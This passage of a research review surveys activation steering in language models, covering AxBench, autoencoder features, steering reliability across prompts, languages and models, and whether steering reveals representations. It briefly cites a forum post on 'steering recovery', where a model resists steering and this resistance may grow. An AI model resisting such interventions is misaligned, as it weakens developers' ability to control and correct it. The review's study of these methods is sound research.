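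The low steering score is harder to interpret because the concepts came from the features' own labels. Every concept therefore supposedly had a matching feature, an advantage no other method had. But Wu and colleagues note that these automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas, and they accept that the autoencoders' low score is at least partly due to poor labels.

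### Relabelling the features

Jørgensen and Hansen investigated this possibility in May 2026 using human-written labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a feature was active. They treated a share above some threshold as a prediction that the post had a certain tag. They then checked how well each feature's predictions matched each tag.

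They measured agreement with an F1 score, adjusted so that rare and common tags could be compared. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of posts picked out by the feature that have the tag, and recall, the share of posts with the tag that the feature picks out. For the tag "baseball", a feature for sport in general would have low precision, and a feature for one baseball team would have low recall.

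They then filtered the matches by dropping tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag. For each pair, they clamped the feature in Gemma 2 9B at 20 different strengths and scored the answers as in AxBench.

On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had for this model in AxBench (roughly 0.6). They still scored below prompting, whose score had also risen. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the procedure on one layer and seven forums, and it also worked on a second layer they had held out from tuning.

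Feature steering now scored nearly as high as prompting for including the concept, so most of the remaining gap must come from answers that were less fluent or ignored the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "an exercise in *controlled* damage" and consider it less useful in production for that reason.

Jørgensen and Hansen say they chose the strength separately for each feature, unlike AxBench, which they say used one strength for all features. But Wu and colleagues report in the AxBench paper that they also chose the strength separately for each concept, though with fewer instructions. In any case, the choice of strength is unlikely to explain the improvement, because when Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with the old labels, the scores were largely consistent with the low ones in AxBench.

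So the new labels and the selection of features must account for most of the gain. The selected features steered better than random ones even when both groups kept their old labels, so selection helped on its own. Filtering by the output score added only a little.

### What the reply leaves open

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench and did not run LoRA on the new concepts. When they ran prompting on those concepts, its score rose, possibly because a tag like "baseball" is easier to understand than many automatic labels. LoRA's score might have risen too. LoRA was also the weaker of the two fine-tuning methods that AxBench tested on this model, so matching it is a modest result.

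A larger problem is how Jørgensen and Hansen chose the concepts. They started with the features and kept the concepts that matched them best, whereas someone who wants to steer a model usually starts with a concept and looks for a feature. Their result shows that an autoencoder contains some features that steer well towards recognisable topics, but not how often a concept chosen in advance would have such a feature.

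This difference may also explain why choosing features by their activations helped in only one of the two studies. Wu and colleagues had to pick a feature for each of their 500 concepts, even when the best match was poor, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the 50 best matches.

Even AxBench doesn't test concepts chosen independently of the features, since its list came from feature labels. Independently chosen concepts would probably be harder for autoencoders, because even large ones lack features for many concepts that the model represents. The results may also not carry over to other models. Jørgensen and Hansen did not manage to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the Llama Scope autoencoders.

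Some of the low scores are the judge's mistakes. With a feature for ornithology amplified, Gemma wrote a life of Walt Disney in which he was a small bird who grew up among finches and sparrows, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. With a feature for Spain amplified, Gemma wrote code with a comment in Spanish, and again received 0. A small trial with Danish students suggested that people would give some higher scores than the judge, but it found no clear sign that the judge favors one method over another. Such a bias is possible, because a prompted model tends to name the concept it was told to include, while a steered model may bring it in indirectly.

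### The same operation with different vectors

In AxBench, difference in means, the linear probe, ReFT-r1 and the features all steer, once trained, by adding a single vector. They differ only in how they find that vector, yet their scores range from 0.098 to 0.543. The features' low score therefore can't be due to a limit on what adding a single vector can do.

Hewitt argues that vectors trained by gradient descent to produce the desired output work better than differences in means and do less harm to the quality of the text. Hewitt cites a companion note, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators* (2026), among the sources for this. In the title, "form" means the operation, such as adding a vector, and "estimator" means the way of computing the vector.

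The AxBench results for ReFT-r1 support Hewitt's claim, since it learns its vector by gradient descent and scored more than twice as high as difference in means. But the supervised steering vector is a counterexample. Gradient descent trains it on the desired responses alone, and it scored 0.026, the lowest of all the methods. Its training lacked the detection step that ReFT-r1 includes, and Wu and colleagues left its length free while fixing the length of the other vectors at 1. So gradient descent can find much better vectors than averaging, but the result depends heavily on how the vector is trained.

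A high steering score is weak evidence that a method has found a direction the model itself uses, because training on the output can produce a high score without finding such a direction.

### Why a prompt might steer better than a vector

Prompting, fine-tuning and steering seem like very different ways to change a model, but all of them end up changing its activations. The link with fine-tuning is easiest to see in a LoRA correction of rank 1, where the matrices B and A shrink to single vectors b and a. The weight matrix used to turn its input x into Wx, and now it produces

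(W + BA)x = Wx + (a · x)b

The rank-1 correction adds the fixed vector b to the layer's output, scaled by a · x, so its strength depends on the input x. If a = (0, 2), b = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), then a · x = 8 and the output moves by (8, 0). If x = (3, 0), then a · x = 0 and the correction doesn't change the output. A rank-1 correction is thus a form of steering that can leave the output for some tokens unchanged. A rank-8 correction adds eight such vectors, each with its own strength.

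Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) generalise this connection in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*. They show that small changes to a model's weights are approximately equivalent to changes to its activations, and from this they derive conditions under which steering can reproduce the effect of fine-tuning. They point out that researchers have so far chosen where and how to intervene by rules of thumb. Some of the gap between fine-tuning and steering in AxBench could come from such choices.

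In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) also treat prompting as a kind of activation steering that the model performs on itself. They found that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Common steering methods change the activations equally at every token, which may be one reason they disrupt the text. For example, if a model is steered toward mentioning alcohol while it answers a question about French greetings, the steering promotes alcohol at every token, even though the answer has few natural places to mention it.

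Heyman and Vandeputte therefore trained small models to imitate the effects of a prompt by estimating the right steering strength for each token from its activation. On several language models, this worked better than existing steering methods, especially when the text had to stay coherent. It also compared favourably with prompting on AxBench. That weakens the conclusion that steering is bound to lose to prompting, although the method needs a prompt that already works to learn from. The result is about how strongly to steer at each token, so it provides no evidence that autoencoder features are better directions than others.

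### Is prompting a fair opponent?

Jørgensen and Hansen write that the comparison with prompting "can seem unfair", because developers train language models to follow instructions. Developers don't train them to handle a vector added to their activations at layer 20. The benchmark's task also suits prompting, since a prompt can simply ask the model to include a concept in its answer. On this view, the score for prompting reflects how well Google trained Gemma, and is weak evidence of whether researchers have found the right directions inside it.

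The objection does not support using feature steering in practice. A user who wants a certain kind of answer has no reason to care why prompting works better, and Jørgensen and Hansen agree that the comparison matters for most applications. *On representation steering* advises researchers to always start with a prompting baseline.

The post is also sceptical of vague claims that steering is efficient. By its estimate, adding a vector increases the computation in a model with 7 billion parameters by about 0.0002 per cent, but a prompt doesn't add much either. Steering would need some other advantage to make up for worse answers. Wu and colleagues mention that users can get round prompting and fine-tuning with jailbreaks, and that neither method is easy to interpret. Steering might do better in these respects, but AxBench doesn't test them.

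To test whether autoencoders have found the directions that matter in a model, it is better to compare their features with other directions than with prompts. Researchers apply a feature and a difference in means in the same way, and instruction training doesn't obviously favour the feature. The AxBench result is most damaging in this comparison, because the features did worse than a difference in means computed from 144 easily obtained texts, even on concepts taken from the features' own labels. Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun difference in means on their new concepts, so it is unclear whether well-chosen features would beat it.

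AxBench also does not test how well methods discover concepts that nobody had thought to specify. Templeton and colleagues expected such discovery to be the main value of features. To test this, a benchmark would have to withhold the list of concepts and score what each method finds.

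## How well does steering carry over to new prompts, languages and combinations of concepts?

Most steering experiments test a direction on one model, in one language, and on prompts similar to those used to find it. In practice, people phrase their questions unpredictably, write in Hindi or send photographs. Developers also replace models, and a product may need two traits at once. A direction can keep working after one of these changes and fail after another, so each change has to be tested separately.

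### New prompts

A vector that works on average can still fail on many individual prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure this prompt by prompt, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them written by a language model to test for a particular trait or attitude. Each question had one answer that showed the behaviour being tested and one that didn't. The steering vector was the difference between the mean activations at the two kinds of answer. They added it at the last token of new questions in two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B.

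To measure the effect, they compared the model's scores for the two answers, before it converts them into probabilities:

m = score(answer with the behaviour) − score(answer without it)

They calculated m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the steerability. For example, if m is −1 at strength −1, 0.5 at strength 0 and 2 at strength 1, the slope is 1.5. A negative slope means that a vector meant to make the behaviour more likely made it less likely.

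An average over many questions can hide negative slopes. Suppose steering raises m by 3 on six out of ten questions and lowers it by 1.5 on the other four. The average change is (18 − 6)/10 = 1.2, which looks like a success even though m fell on 40 per cent of the questions. In several of Tan and colleagues' datasets, it fell on almost half of the questions. Some datasets contained two distinct clusters of questions, one where m rose and one where it fell.

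Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found much the same on 36 datasets with the same Llama model. Steering shifted the model the wrong way on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets. Not all of these shifts would change the model's answer, since the model may have preferred that answer by a wide margin. But a developer who adds a vector to make every answer safer would make some answers slightly less safe.

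Some of the variation has nothing to do with the behaviour. Tan and colleagues randomised whether A or B marked the answer showing the behaviour, so that the vector wouldn't simply favour one letter. Steering still worked much better on some datasets when A marked that answer, and on others when B did. This bias differs from a model's ordinary preference for one letter because it affects how far steering can move the answer, and balancing the training data doesn't remove it. In some datasets, the letters and the choice between "yes" and "no" explained much of the variation, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

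Braun and colleagues looked for signs that a steering vector would be unreliable in the activations used to compute it. For each training question, they subtract the activation at the answer without the behaviour from the activation at the answer with it, and the vector is the average of these differences. If two questions give (4, 1) and (4, −1), the average is (4, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with it. If they give (1, 4) and (1, −4), the average is (1, 0), which points in the same direction but represents neither question well, since the similarity is only 0.24. Datasets with high similarity had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

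The other warning sign is overlap between the two groups of activations. The researchers projected the activations onto the line through the two group means and computed

d′ = (p₊ − p₋)/s

where p₊ and p₋ are the groups' average positions on the line and s is the typical spread within a group. In the datasets that steered best, the groups didn't overlap at all. This may seem to conflict with AxBench, where probes detected concepts well and steered badly. But AxBench compared different ways of finding a direction for the same concepts, whereas Braun and colleagues always used a difference in means and compared behaviours.

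A longer investigation, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), reports the same two predictors. Researchers can calculate both before steering, so they could use them to drop behaviours that are likely to respond badly to it. So far, though, the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and simple difference-in-means vectors.

Braun and colleagues also built vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions and some with worked examples. On average all seven kinds worked, and none was clearly best. But the vectors for one behaviour could point in very different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Random variation in the training questions can't account for this, because with a few hundred questions, vectors from different samples of the same kind of prompt had similarities above 0.99. So there may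 be no single direction for a behaviour.

All of these tests used questions of the same type as the training questions. Tan and colleagues then added an instruction encouraging or discouraging the behaviour to either the user's message or the system message, which holds a developer's standing instructions. Behaviours that had steered well before mostly still did. The rank correlation between steerability on familiar and on changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The effects were weaker on average, especially in Qwen.

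To isolate the loss caused by changing the prompts, they divided each transferred vector's slope by the slope of a vector built from the changed prompts. Slopes of 0.6 and 0.8, for example, give a ratio of 0.75. This ratio tended to be lower when the added instruction had a larger effect on the unsteered model, with correlations of −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. The relationship is weak but inconvenient, because people mostly want steering to produce behaviour that the model wouldn't otherwise show.

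Beaglehole and colleagues give some more encouraging examples. They computed a sentiment direction from prompts that asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate customers' reviews of household appliances. Steered with this direction, the model wrote a negative review of a Harry Potter film and a positive one of a student's poor homework. Across 100 items, the average rating rose and fell with the steering strength, passing through moderate values. They also asked about the accomplishments of Cam Newton, the football player, while steering towards Isaac Newton, and the model described Cam Newton as an English mathematician born in 1646 who wrote the *Principia*.

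So the direction overrode a name the user had typed. But the researchers tuned the steering strength for the Newton examples, and we can't tell from a few successes how often steering would have moved the output the wrong way on other prompts. Even the sentiment result is an average over 100 items, and Tan and colleagues showed that such averages can hide failures.

Transfer to new prompts also helps test the linear representation hypothesis, which predicts that one direction should work everywhere. Tan and colleagues point out that a smooth function looks linear over a small enough range, so a vector that works only on prompts like its training prompts is weak evidence for the hypothesis. Their transfer results partly support it.

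Both reliability studies score a single token, the choice between two answers, in models from 2023 and early 2024. They do not show whether a vector keeps its effect over a long conversation, or over the pages of reasoning a newer model may write before answering.

### Other languages and images

Like the Golden Gate Bridge feature, many features in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to images and to text in several languages, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. The features for brain science, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure, for example, responded to relevant images. Some features responded both to instances of a concept and to discussions of it. Templeton and colleagues give the example of code with security vulnerabilities and abstract writing about them.

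The feature's activations show that the model represents a photograph of the bridge and a French sentence about it partly along the same direction, but not whether amplifying the feature would make the model bring up the bridge in a French conversation. This is worth testing because what activates a feature is only weakly linked to what it promotes.

The strictest test is to build a direction from prompts in one language and steer with it in another. Success between languages that share few words would be hard to explain by vocabulary. Building a new direction in each language is a weaker test, since it shows only that the procedure works in both. Beaglehole and colleagues report that concept directions transfer between human languages, and UC San Diego adds that the method worked in Chinese and Hindi as well as English.

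There is at least one example of steering for images. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* describes a "conspiracy theorist" direction that researchers found in a large model that handles both pictures and text. When they amplified it and asked about the origins of the "Blue Marble", the photograph of the Earth from Apollo 17, the model answered like a conspiracy theorist. The researchers find such a direction by comparing about 100 prompts related to conspiracies with 100 that aren't, so its effect extended to a subject well outside a typical set of training prompts.

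Earlier work that Wong and colleagues review suggests that, in models trained mostly on English, the middle layers represent meaning in a form that is shared across languages and close to English. The later layers then turn this into words in the output language. If so, steering along a concept direction in the middle layers should affect the content of an answer in any language, and steering in the later layers could change the language without changing the content.

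Wong and colleagues found that, in Llama 3.1 8B, features for particular languages were much more active in late layers, and removing them there generally did more harm. The top feature for each language other than English was strongly active on that language and almost inactive on the other four they examined.

They then used these features to choose the language of a translation. The prompt asked the model to translate an English sentence into "a target language" without naming one, so the steering vector had to supply the choice. To build the vector, they took the few language-specific features that were most active on average and added up their directions, each weighted by its average activation:

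v = f̄₁d₁ + f̄₂d₂ + …

If the averages were 6 and 2, for example, v would be 6d₁ + 2d₂, so the first feature would dominate. The researchers scaled v to length 1 and added it at one layer, using a strength they had tuned on separate sentences.

The score multiplied the model's accuracy in producing the right language by BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation's wording matches a reference. An output therefore scores zero if it is nonsense or in the wrong language, however fluent. Across three models, three collections of sentences and twelve languages, the method had a higher average score than the other steering methods compared, including some that need matched translations.

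This is a much better result for autoencoder features than the one in AxBench. But language may be an unusually favourable case, because almost every token of a text carries some sign of its language, whereas a concept such as baseball belongs in only a few places. Wong and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark of language steering, CLaS-Bench, in which difference in means consistently did better than more complicated methods.

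Language directions also seem to transfer between tasks. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) used them to improve how well a model learns tasks from examples in its prompt, and found that directions from one task worked on others. The directions clustered by language family. This is a sign of real linguistic structure, but it may also cause interference, since steering towards one language would partly steer towards related languages.

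### Other models

A behaviour that is easy to steer in one model is probably easy to steer in another. Tan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.77 between the steerability of their datasets in Llama 2 7B and in Qwen 1.5 14B, which differ in size, design and training data. The correlation fell to 0.59 when the prompts were changed. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

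*SteeringControl* (2025) compared five popular steering methods on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that good results depended on the particular combination of method, model and behaviour. This is compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding, because they used only one method, and a correlation of 0.77 still allows many behaviours to steer well in one model and badly in the other.

The *Science* paper reports that newer and larger models are more steerable. Steerability here means the share of 512 concepts, ranging from a fear of buttons to the persona of Ada Lovelace, that steering brings out in the model's answers. The experiments covered open models such as Llama and DeepSeek. According to UC San Diego, the team could not test closed commercial models such as Claude.

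But Davarmanesh and colleagues nearly doubled Llama 3.1 8B's score by changing how they extracted the directions. So a difference in score between two models may be partly due to how well the same extraction method suits each one.

The best layers to steer can differ between models. One study scored each layer by how often attention from the token used for extraction to the instruction that evoked the concept was significantly higher than chance. Steering the highest-scoring layers worked much better than steering the lowest-scoring ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were highest in the middle of the model, roughly layers 5 to 20. In the larger models, only a small group of layers stood out, generally towards the front in Llama 3.3 70B and towards the back in the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen 2.5. A rule such as "steer the middle layers", which suits small models, may therefore fail in large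 ones.

AxBench found no such improvement with size, but it also requires an answer to follow the user's instruction. Larger models might well express a steered concept more readily without getting better at following the instruction at the same time.

The trend may not continue, however. A forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, discusses "steering recovery" in Llama 3.3 70B, in which the model resists steering. The author thinks this resistance could grow as quickly as evaluation awareness has, but wants better experiments on larger models. The post also suggests that edits to autoencoder features may keep working longer than simple contrastive vectors.

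Moving a vector itself from one model to another takes an extra step. Two separately trained models may have activations of different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the seventh number in one has no particular relation to the seventh number in the other. But researchers can run both models on the same texts and fit a linear map from the activations of model A to those of model B:

h_B ≈ W h_A + c

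If the fit is good, a difference in means carries over as well. The constant c cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

v_B ≈ W v_A

Researchers have used linear maps of this kind to steer one model with another's vectors, including larger models with vectors from smaller ones. A single map worked for several concepts. For one concept, it is simpler to run the labelled texts through the new model and compute a new direction, so a map saves work only when there are many directions to transfer. The result is more interesting as evidence that different models arrange their concepts in similar ways.

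Steering vectors can sometimes be transferred between closely related models without a map between their activations. For example, vectors from an instruction-tuned model can improve the base model it came from. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and may leave its directions largely in place, which would help explain the transfer.

### Several concepts at once

If concepts combine by addition, steering towards two of them should only require adding both directions:

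x' = x + α₁d₁ + α₂d₂

If d₁ and d₂ have length 1, adding α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ to an activation changes the reading along d₁ by α₁ + α₂ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions. Suppose both strengths are 10. If the directions are perpendicular, each reading rises by 10. If the cosine is −0.6, each rises by only 10 − 6 = 4, because the two pushes partly cancel. But when the directions are perpendicular, the combined push has a length of about 14, so it disturbs the activation more than either push alone would. If it is scaled back to a length of 10, each reading rises by only about 7.

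Beaglehole and colleagues report that they could steer models toward two concepts at once by adding a weighted sum of the concepts' directions at every layer. When they combined directions for harmful or dishonest content with directions for poetry or Shakespearean English, the answers had both properties. They present this as an advantage of their method, since earlier researchers had failed to combine concepts by summing vectors at the same layer.

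In one of those earlier attempts, *Extending activation steering to broad skills and multiple behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) steered models to be more or less short-sighted and wealth-seeking, among other behaviours. Merging the vectors for several behaviours into one largely failed, but adding each vector at a different place in the model looked promising.

Sharing a layer can't be the whole reason two vectors interfere, because Beaglehole and colleagues added both directions to the same layers and still succeeded. But they steered nearly every layer of the model, so the change at any one layer could be smaller. They also found their directions with the Recursive Feature Machine, which may pick up fewer incidental differences between texts than simpler methods do.

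The choice of concepts could matter as much as the method. A style such as verse hardly conflicts with a subject, because almost any content can be put into verse, but two attitudes may favour different decisions. The evidence also differs in strength, because a few successful examples don't show how often combining concepts works. A fairer comparison would use the Recursive Feature Machine to build directions for the behaviours that van der Weij and colleagues used, and add them first at one layer, then at all layers.

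Other results also suggest that combinations need their own tests. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that suppressing any one of three features in Qwen was harmless, but suppressing all three together ruined a soup recipe. Hewitt has constructed steering vectors whose sum produces a behaviour unrelated to what either vector produces alone.

Many uses would also require control over how strongly each concept appears. *Beyond Steering* (2025) gives the example of setting how humorous or persuasive a passage should be on a continuous scale, and describes this as harder when several concepts are involved. One reason, as the arithmetic above shows, is that adjusting either concept also changes the reading for the other unless their directions are perpendicular. If the directions were known and the model were perfectly linear, a researcher could solve for strengths that give the desired readings.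 But a real model's response also varies from prompt to prompt, so strengths that work for one passage may be wrong for the next.

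## Does successful steering show how a model represents a concept?

If adding a direction to a model's activations makes the model write about bridges, the experiment shows that the later layers turn the added activation into text about bridges. The model represents bridges by that direction only if it also produces activations along the direction on its own when a text mentions a bridge, and its later layers normally use those activations. Steering alone can't establish either condition, because the researcher supplies the activation.

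Even when a small push works, many different directions could have had the same effect. By the attribution formula given earlier, adding αd changes an output score by about α(g · d), where g is the gradient. Suppose g = (2, 1, 0). The directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 5) all give g · d = 2, so all three raise the score by about the same amount, although the second is perpendicular to the first and the third points mostly along the third axis. If a model's activations have 4,096 numbers, so does d, and the change in one score puts only one constraint on them. Testing more outputs on more prompts adds constraints, but checking only whether the text mentions bridges adds few.

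Developers need the direction that the model itself uses if they want to monitor a concept in the activations or delete it, but not if they only want to change behaviour.

### One vector, four behaviours

In November 2026, Hewitt of Columbia University published two experiments that bear directly on this question. Both used steering vectors trained by gradient descent to make desired responses more probable, with a penalty meant to limit other changes to the model's output.

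In the first experiment, a single vector v steered for four different tasks depending on its strength. One of the tasks was writing with negative sentiment. Adding α₁v steered for the first task alone, α₂v for the second alone, and so on. In the second experiment, v₁ and v₂ each steered for a different task, and their sum steered for a third, unrelated task.

Each result contradicts one of Olah's two rules. If a concept's intensity corresponds to the length of its vector, a longer vector should produce more of the same behaviour, but lengthening Hewitt's first vector produces a different behaviour. If concepts combine by addition, the sum of a vector for informal writing and a vector for feedback should produce informal feedback. But adding Hewitt's second pair of vectors produces something that neither vector produces alone.

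Neither result is mysterious given what the later layers can compute. Suppose that a layer reads the strength α along v with three units that respond only above thresholds of 1, 2 and 3, and combines them as

b(α) = ReLU(α − 1) − 2 ReLU(α − 2) + ReLU(α − 3)

If α is the steering strength, the sum ReLU(α − 1) − 2ReLU(α − 2) + ReLU(α − 3) is 0 up to α = 1, rises to 1 at α = 2, and is 0 again from α = 3 onwards. Three more units with thresholds of 4, 5 and 6 would peak at α = 5, so the same direction can switch on one behaviour at strength 2 and another at strength 5. With two vectors at strengths a₁ and a₂, a unit that computes ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1) outputs 0 when only one is present at strength 1, and 1 when both are. These units are only an illustration, since the experiments don't identify the mechanism inside the model.

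It also suggests a defence of the linear hypothesis, which is only about how a model stores concepts, not the computation that follows. A defender can accept the results of both experiments and still deny that Hewitt's vectors represent anything.

But under that defence, we can no longer infer representation from steering. If v represents all four tasks, the rule about intensity is false for v. If it represents none of them, then a vector can steer a model on tasks it doesn't represent.

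### Are trained vectors too unnatural to count?

Hewitt anticipates the objection that these vectors are artificial. Gradient descent adjusts thousands of numbers, so it may find a vector that exploits a quirk of the later layers. A difference in means or an autoencoder feature comes from activations the model produced, so it might seem more likely to match one of the model's own concepts.

Hewitt sees no reason to call those vectors more natural. Averages of activations in a space of thousands of dimensions are odd objects too. For instance, the average of points spread around a circle lies at the centre, where there may be no points. Hewitt also notes that trained vectors perform better, and invites anyone who thinks naturalness is critical to define it formally and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples.

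The point about performance is the weakest part of this reply. Some of the trained directions that Hsu and colleagues tested steered well but were poor detectors, so a direction can steer well even if the model seldom writes along it. The demand for a definition is harder to answer. One possible definition counts a direction as natural only if activation along it rises when the concept appears in ordinary text and removing the direction also removes the concept. Repeating the two experiments with vectors that pass this test would show whether the objection holds.

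Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's results with the disclaimer feature and the soup recipe showed that autoencoder features can also break the two rules. Those cases are harder to interpret than Hewitt's because the text was damaged, but nobody had trained the features to break the rules.

Hewitt also cites recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, that learned to repeat sequences. Through ordinary training, without a steering vector, they came to represent position in onion-like layers. Their relevance to large language models is uncertain, which is partly why Hewitt also ran experiments on common ones.

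Some concepts may still be linear. Hewitt uses Smith's 2024 distinction between a strong hypothesis, that all of a model's features are linear, and a weak one, that only some are. The experiments count against the strong version, but Hewitt accepts that using a direction linearly in some contexts is "an interesting approximation". Hewitt advises researchers to expect that a network may process any intervention in a complicated way, and to rely on thorough evaluation of the results.

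Shukla directly tests the inference in *Behavior Is Not Representation*. If a steering vector encodes a concept, breaking the vector down into autoencoder features should reveal the feature for that concept. Shukla tried this with 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4 per cent of the time, and the rate was not significantly above chance for any of the 20 combinations of method and layer.

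This is strong evidence that steering vectors and labelled features don't match, but it doesn't show which is wrong. Many of the concepts came from AxBench, whose feature labels are unreliable. Autoencoders also learn to rebuild whole activations from positive amounts of their features, while a steering vector is often a difference between activations, which can require negative amounts.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) proposes a different geometry, in which each concept has a central axis and a plane perpendicular to it. Some sectors of the plane are sensitive to steering and others are not, so the same intervention can work on one prompt and fail on another. That would fit the failures on individual prompts that Tan and colleagues measured. It would also mean that the effect of any direction depends on the rest of the activation.

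### Days of the week

Some concepts seem to need more than one direction even in ordinary activations. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in calendar order around one circle and the months around another.

They first asked when a two-dimensional representation is really two simpler ones. Latitude and longitude can vary independently, so one can treat them as separate concepts. Breeds of dog are mutually exclusive, so each can have its own direction. A unit circle fits neither description, because its coordinates depend on each other (if the first is 1, the second must be 0) and both are nonzero at most points.

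The researchers searched for such shapes by grouping autoencoder features with similar directions and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. This works because the sparsity penalty discourages activating several features at once. Describing a circle by two coordinates would require two active features for most points, so an autoencoder tends to represent it with many features, each covering a small stretch. Experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use the circles to calculate, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

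Engels and colleagues regard the circles as linear in one sense, since each lies in a flat plane, and Olah's rules allow for that. But a circle still defeats simple steering. Put Monday at 0° on a circle of radius 1, at (1, 0). Tuesday is then at about 51°, or (0.62, 0.78), and the vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding this vector to Thursday, which is at about 154°, gives

(−0.90, 0.43) + (−0.38, 0.78) = (−1.28, 1.21)

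This point lies well outside the circle at about 137°, between Wednesday and Thursday. The vector that moves Monday forward by a day therefore moves Thursday back towards Wednesday. A researcher who tested it only on sentences about Monday would wrongly conclude that it was the direction for "one day later", when no single direction moves every day forward.

The circle may be less meaningful than it looks. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether points between two days on the circle have any meaning in the model. They averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations for each day and fitted a smooth ring through the seven averages. They then steered around the ring in equal steps at layer 2, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train."

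A step changed later layers only a little near each day, but a lot between days. The researchers also measured sensitivity, which is how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the activation at layer 28. Earlier work had found low sensitivity near the activations a model normally produces. Around the ring, sensitivity had seven low points, one at each day, and these extended inward and outward like the spokes of a wheel.

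The seven weekday tokens in the model's output could account for part of this pattern. When the researchers excluded them, it weakened but did not disappear.

Gupta and colleagues then looked for anything that might occupy the gaps between days on the ring. Engels and colleagues had reported that an early or late time of day shifts a day's position towards its neighbour, as expected if the ring represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues also found such shifts, but they were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, and a phrase unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Steering part of the way towards the next day hardly changed the hour at which the model expected a train to leave. An equally large push off the ring, along the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. In web excerpts ending in a weekday,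 the activations formed seven clusters with empty gaps between them.

Steering at layer 28 gave much smoother changes than steering at layer 2. A researcher who steered only at layer 28 might conclude that the model represents time continuously, although ordinary text never puts the model in the positions between days. Gupta and colleagues expect late layers to represent the output more than the concept, so a smooth response there may only be a gradual shift in next-token probabilities.

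Uncertainty between two days also varied mainly along the spokes. This resembles Olah's example of the rule about intensity, in which an ambiguous reference to Monday produces a shorter vector for Monday. So the rule seems to hold for the model in at least one natural case, even though Hewitt could construct a vector that breaks it.

### Pathways the model does not normally use

An intervention can also succeed through a part of the model that plays no role in its ordinary behaviour. Makelov, Lange and Nanda demonstrated this for patching in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). Patching replaces the part of an activation that lies along some direction with the corresponding part from another input.

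A made-up example shows the problem. Suppose a model turns an input a into the activation (a, a, 0), and its output is the first coordinate plus twice the third. The model passes a to the output through the first coordinate. The second also equals a but doesn't affect the output. The third would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 for every input, so it is a dormant pathway.

Now consider the direction v = (0, 0.71, 0.71). The activation along v is 0.71 when a = 1 and 3.54 when a = 5, so v looks like a good detector of the input. To patch the first case with the second, the researcher adds the difference of 2.83 along v:

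(1, 1, 0) + 2.83 × (0, 0.71, 0.71) = (1, 3, 2)

The output is now 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, the same as when a = 5. The direction passes the detection test because its second coordinate tracks the input, and it passes the intervention test because its third coordinate affects the output. Yet the model never uses this direction to carry a.

Patching each coordinate separately shows the mistake. Changing the second gives (1, 5, 0), and the output stays at 1. The third has the same value for both inputs, so patching it changes nothing. Only patching the first coordinate, which v leaves out, changes the output. Steering by addition is more prone to this mistake than patching, since a researcher can change the dormant coordinate directly, even if that coordinate doesn't vary with the input.

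One safeguard is to check which connections are active in ordinary text. Anthropic's study of downstream connections, in the *Circuits Updates* of May 2026, ranks the later features that a given feature affects. It weights each connection by statistics on how the two features are active together, so a pathway that is normally inactive should get little weight.

The study describes two features that are both active on the word "green" and both promote green-related tokens. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, inhibiting the first feature changed the answer to red, and inhibiting the second had no effect. The second feature was connected mainly to features for the hexadecimal codes that specify colours in software. When the question was about the hex value of green, inhibiting that feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue. "The direction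 for green" is therefore ambiguous in this model, because it could refer to either feature.

To test whether connections help more generally, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which steered the model on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group, and its score was the average position of the feature that worked, from 0 for first place to 1 for last. With the usual descriptions, it scored 0.446, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Adding the connections improved the score to 0.355. Anthropic calls the work preliminary, and most of the problem remains unsolved.

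### Do retrained autoencoders find the same features?

Autoencoder features are the obvious candidates for the units a model itself uses to represent concepts, because no one specifies the concepts in advance. If they are those units, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find the same features.

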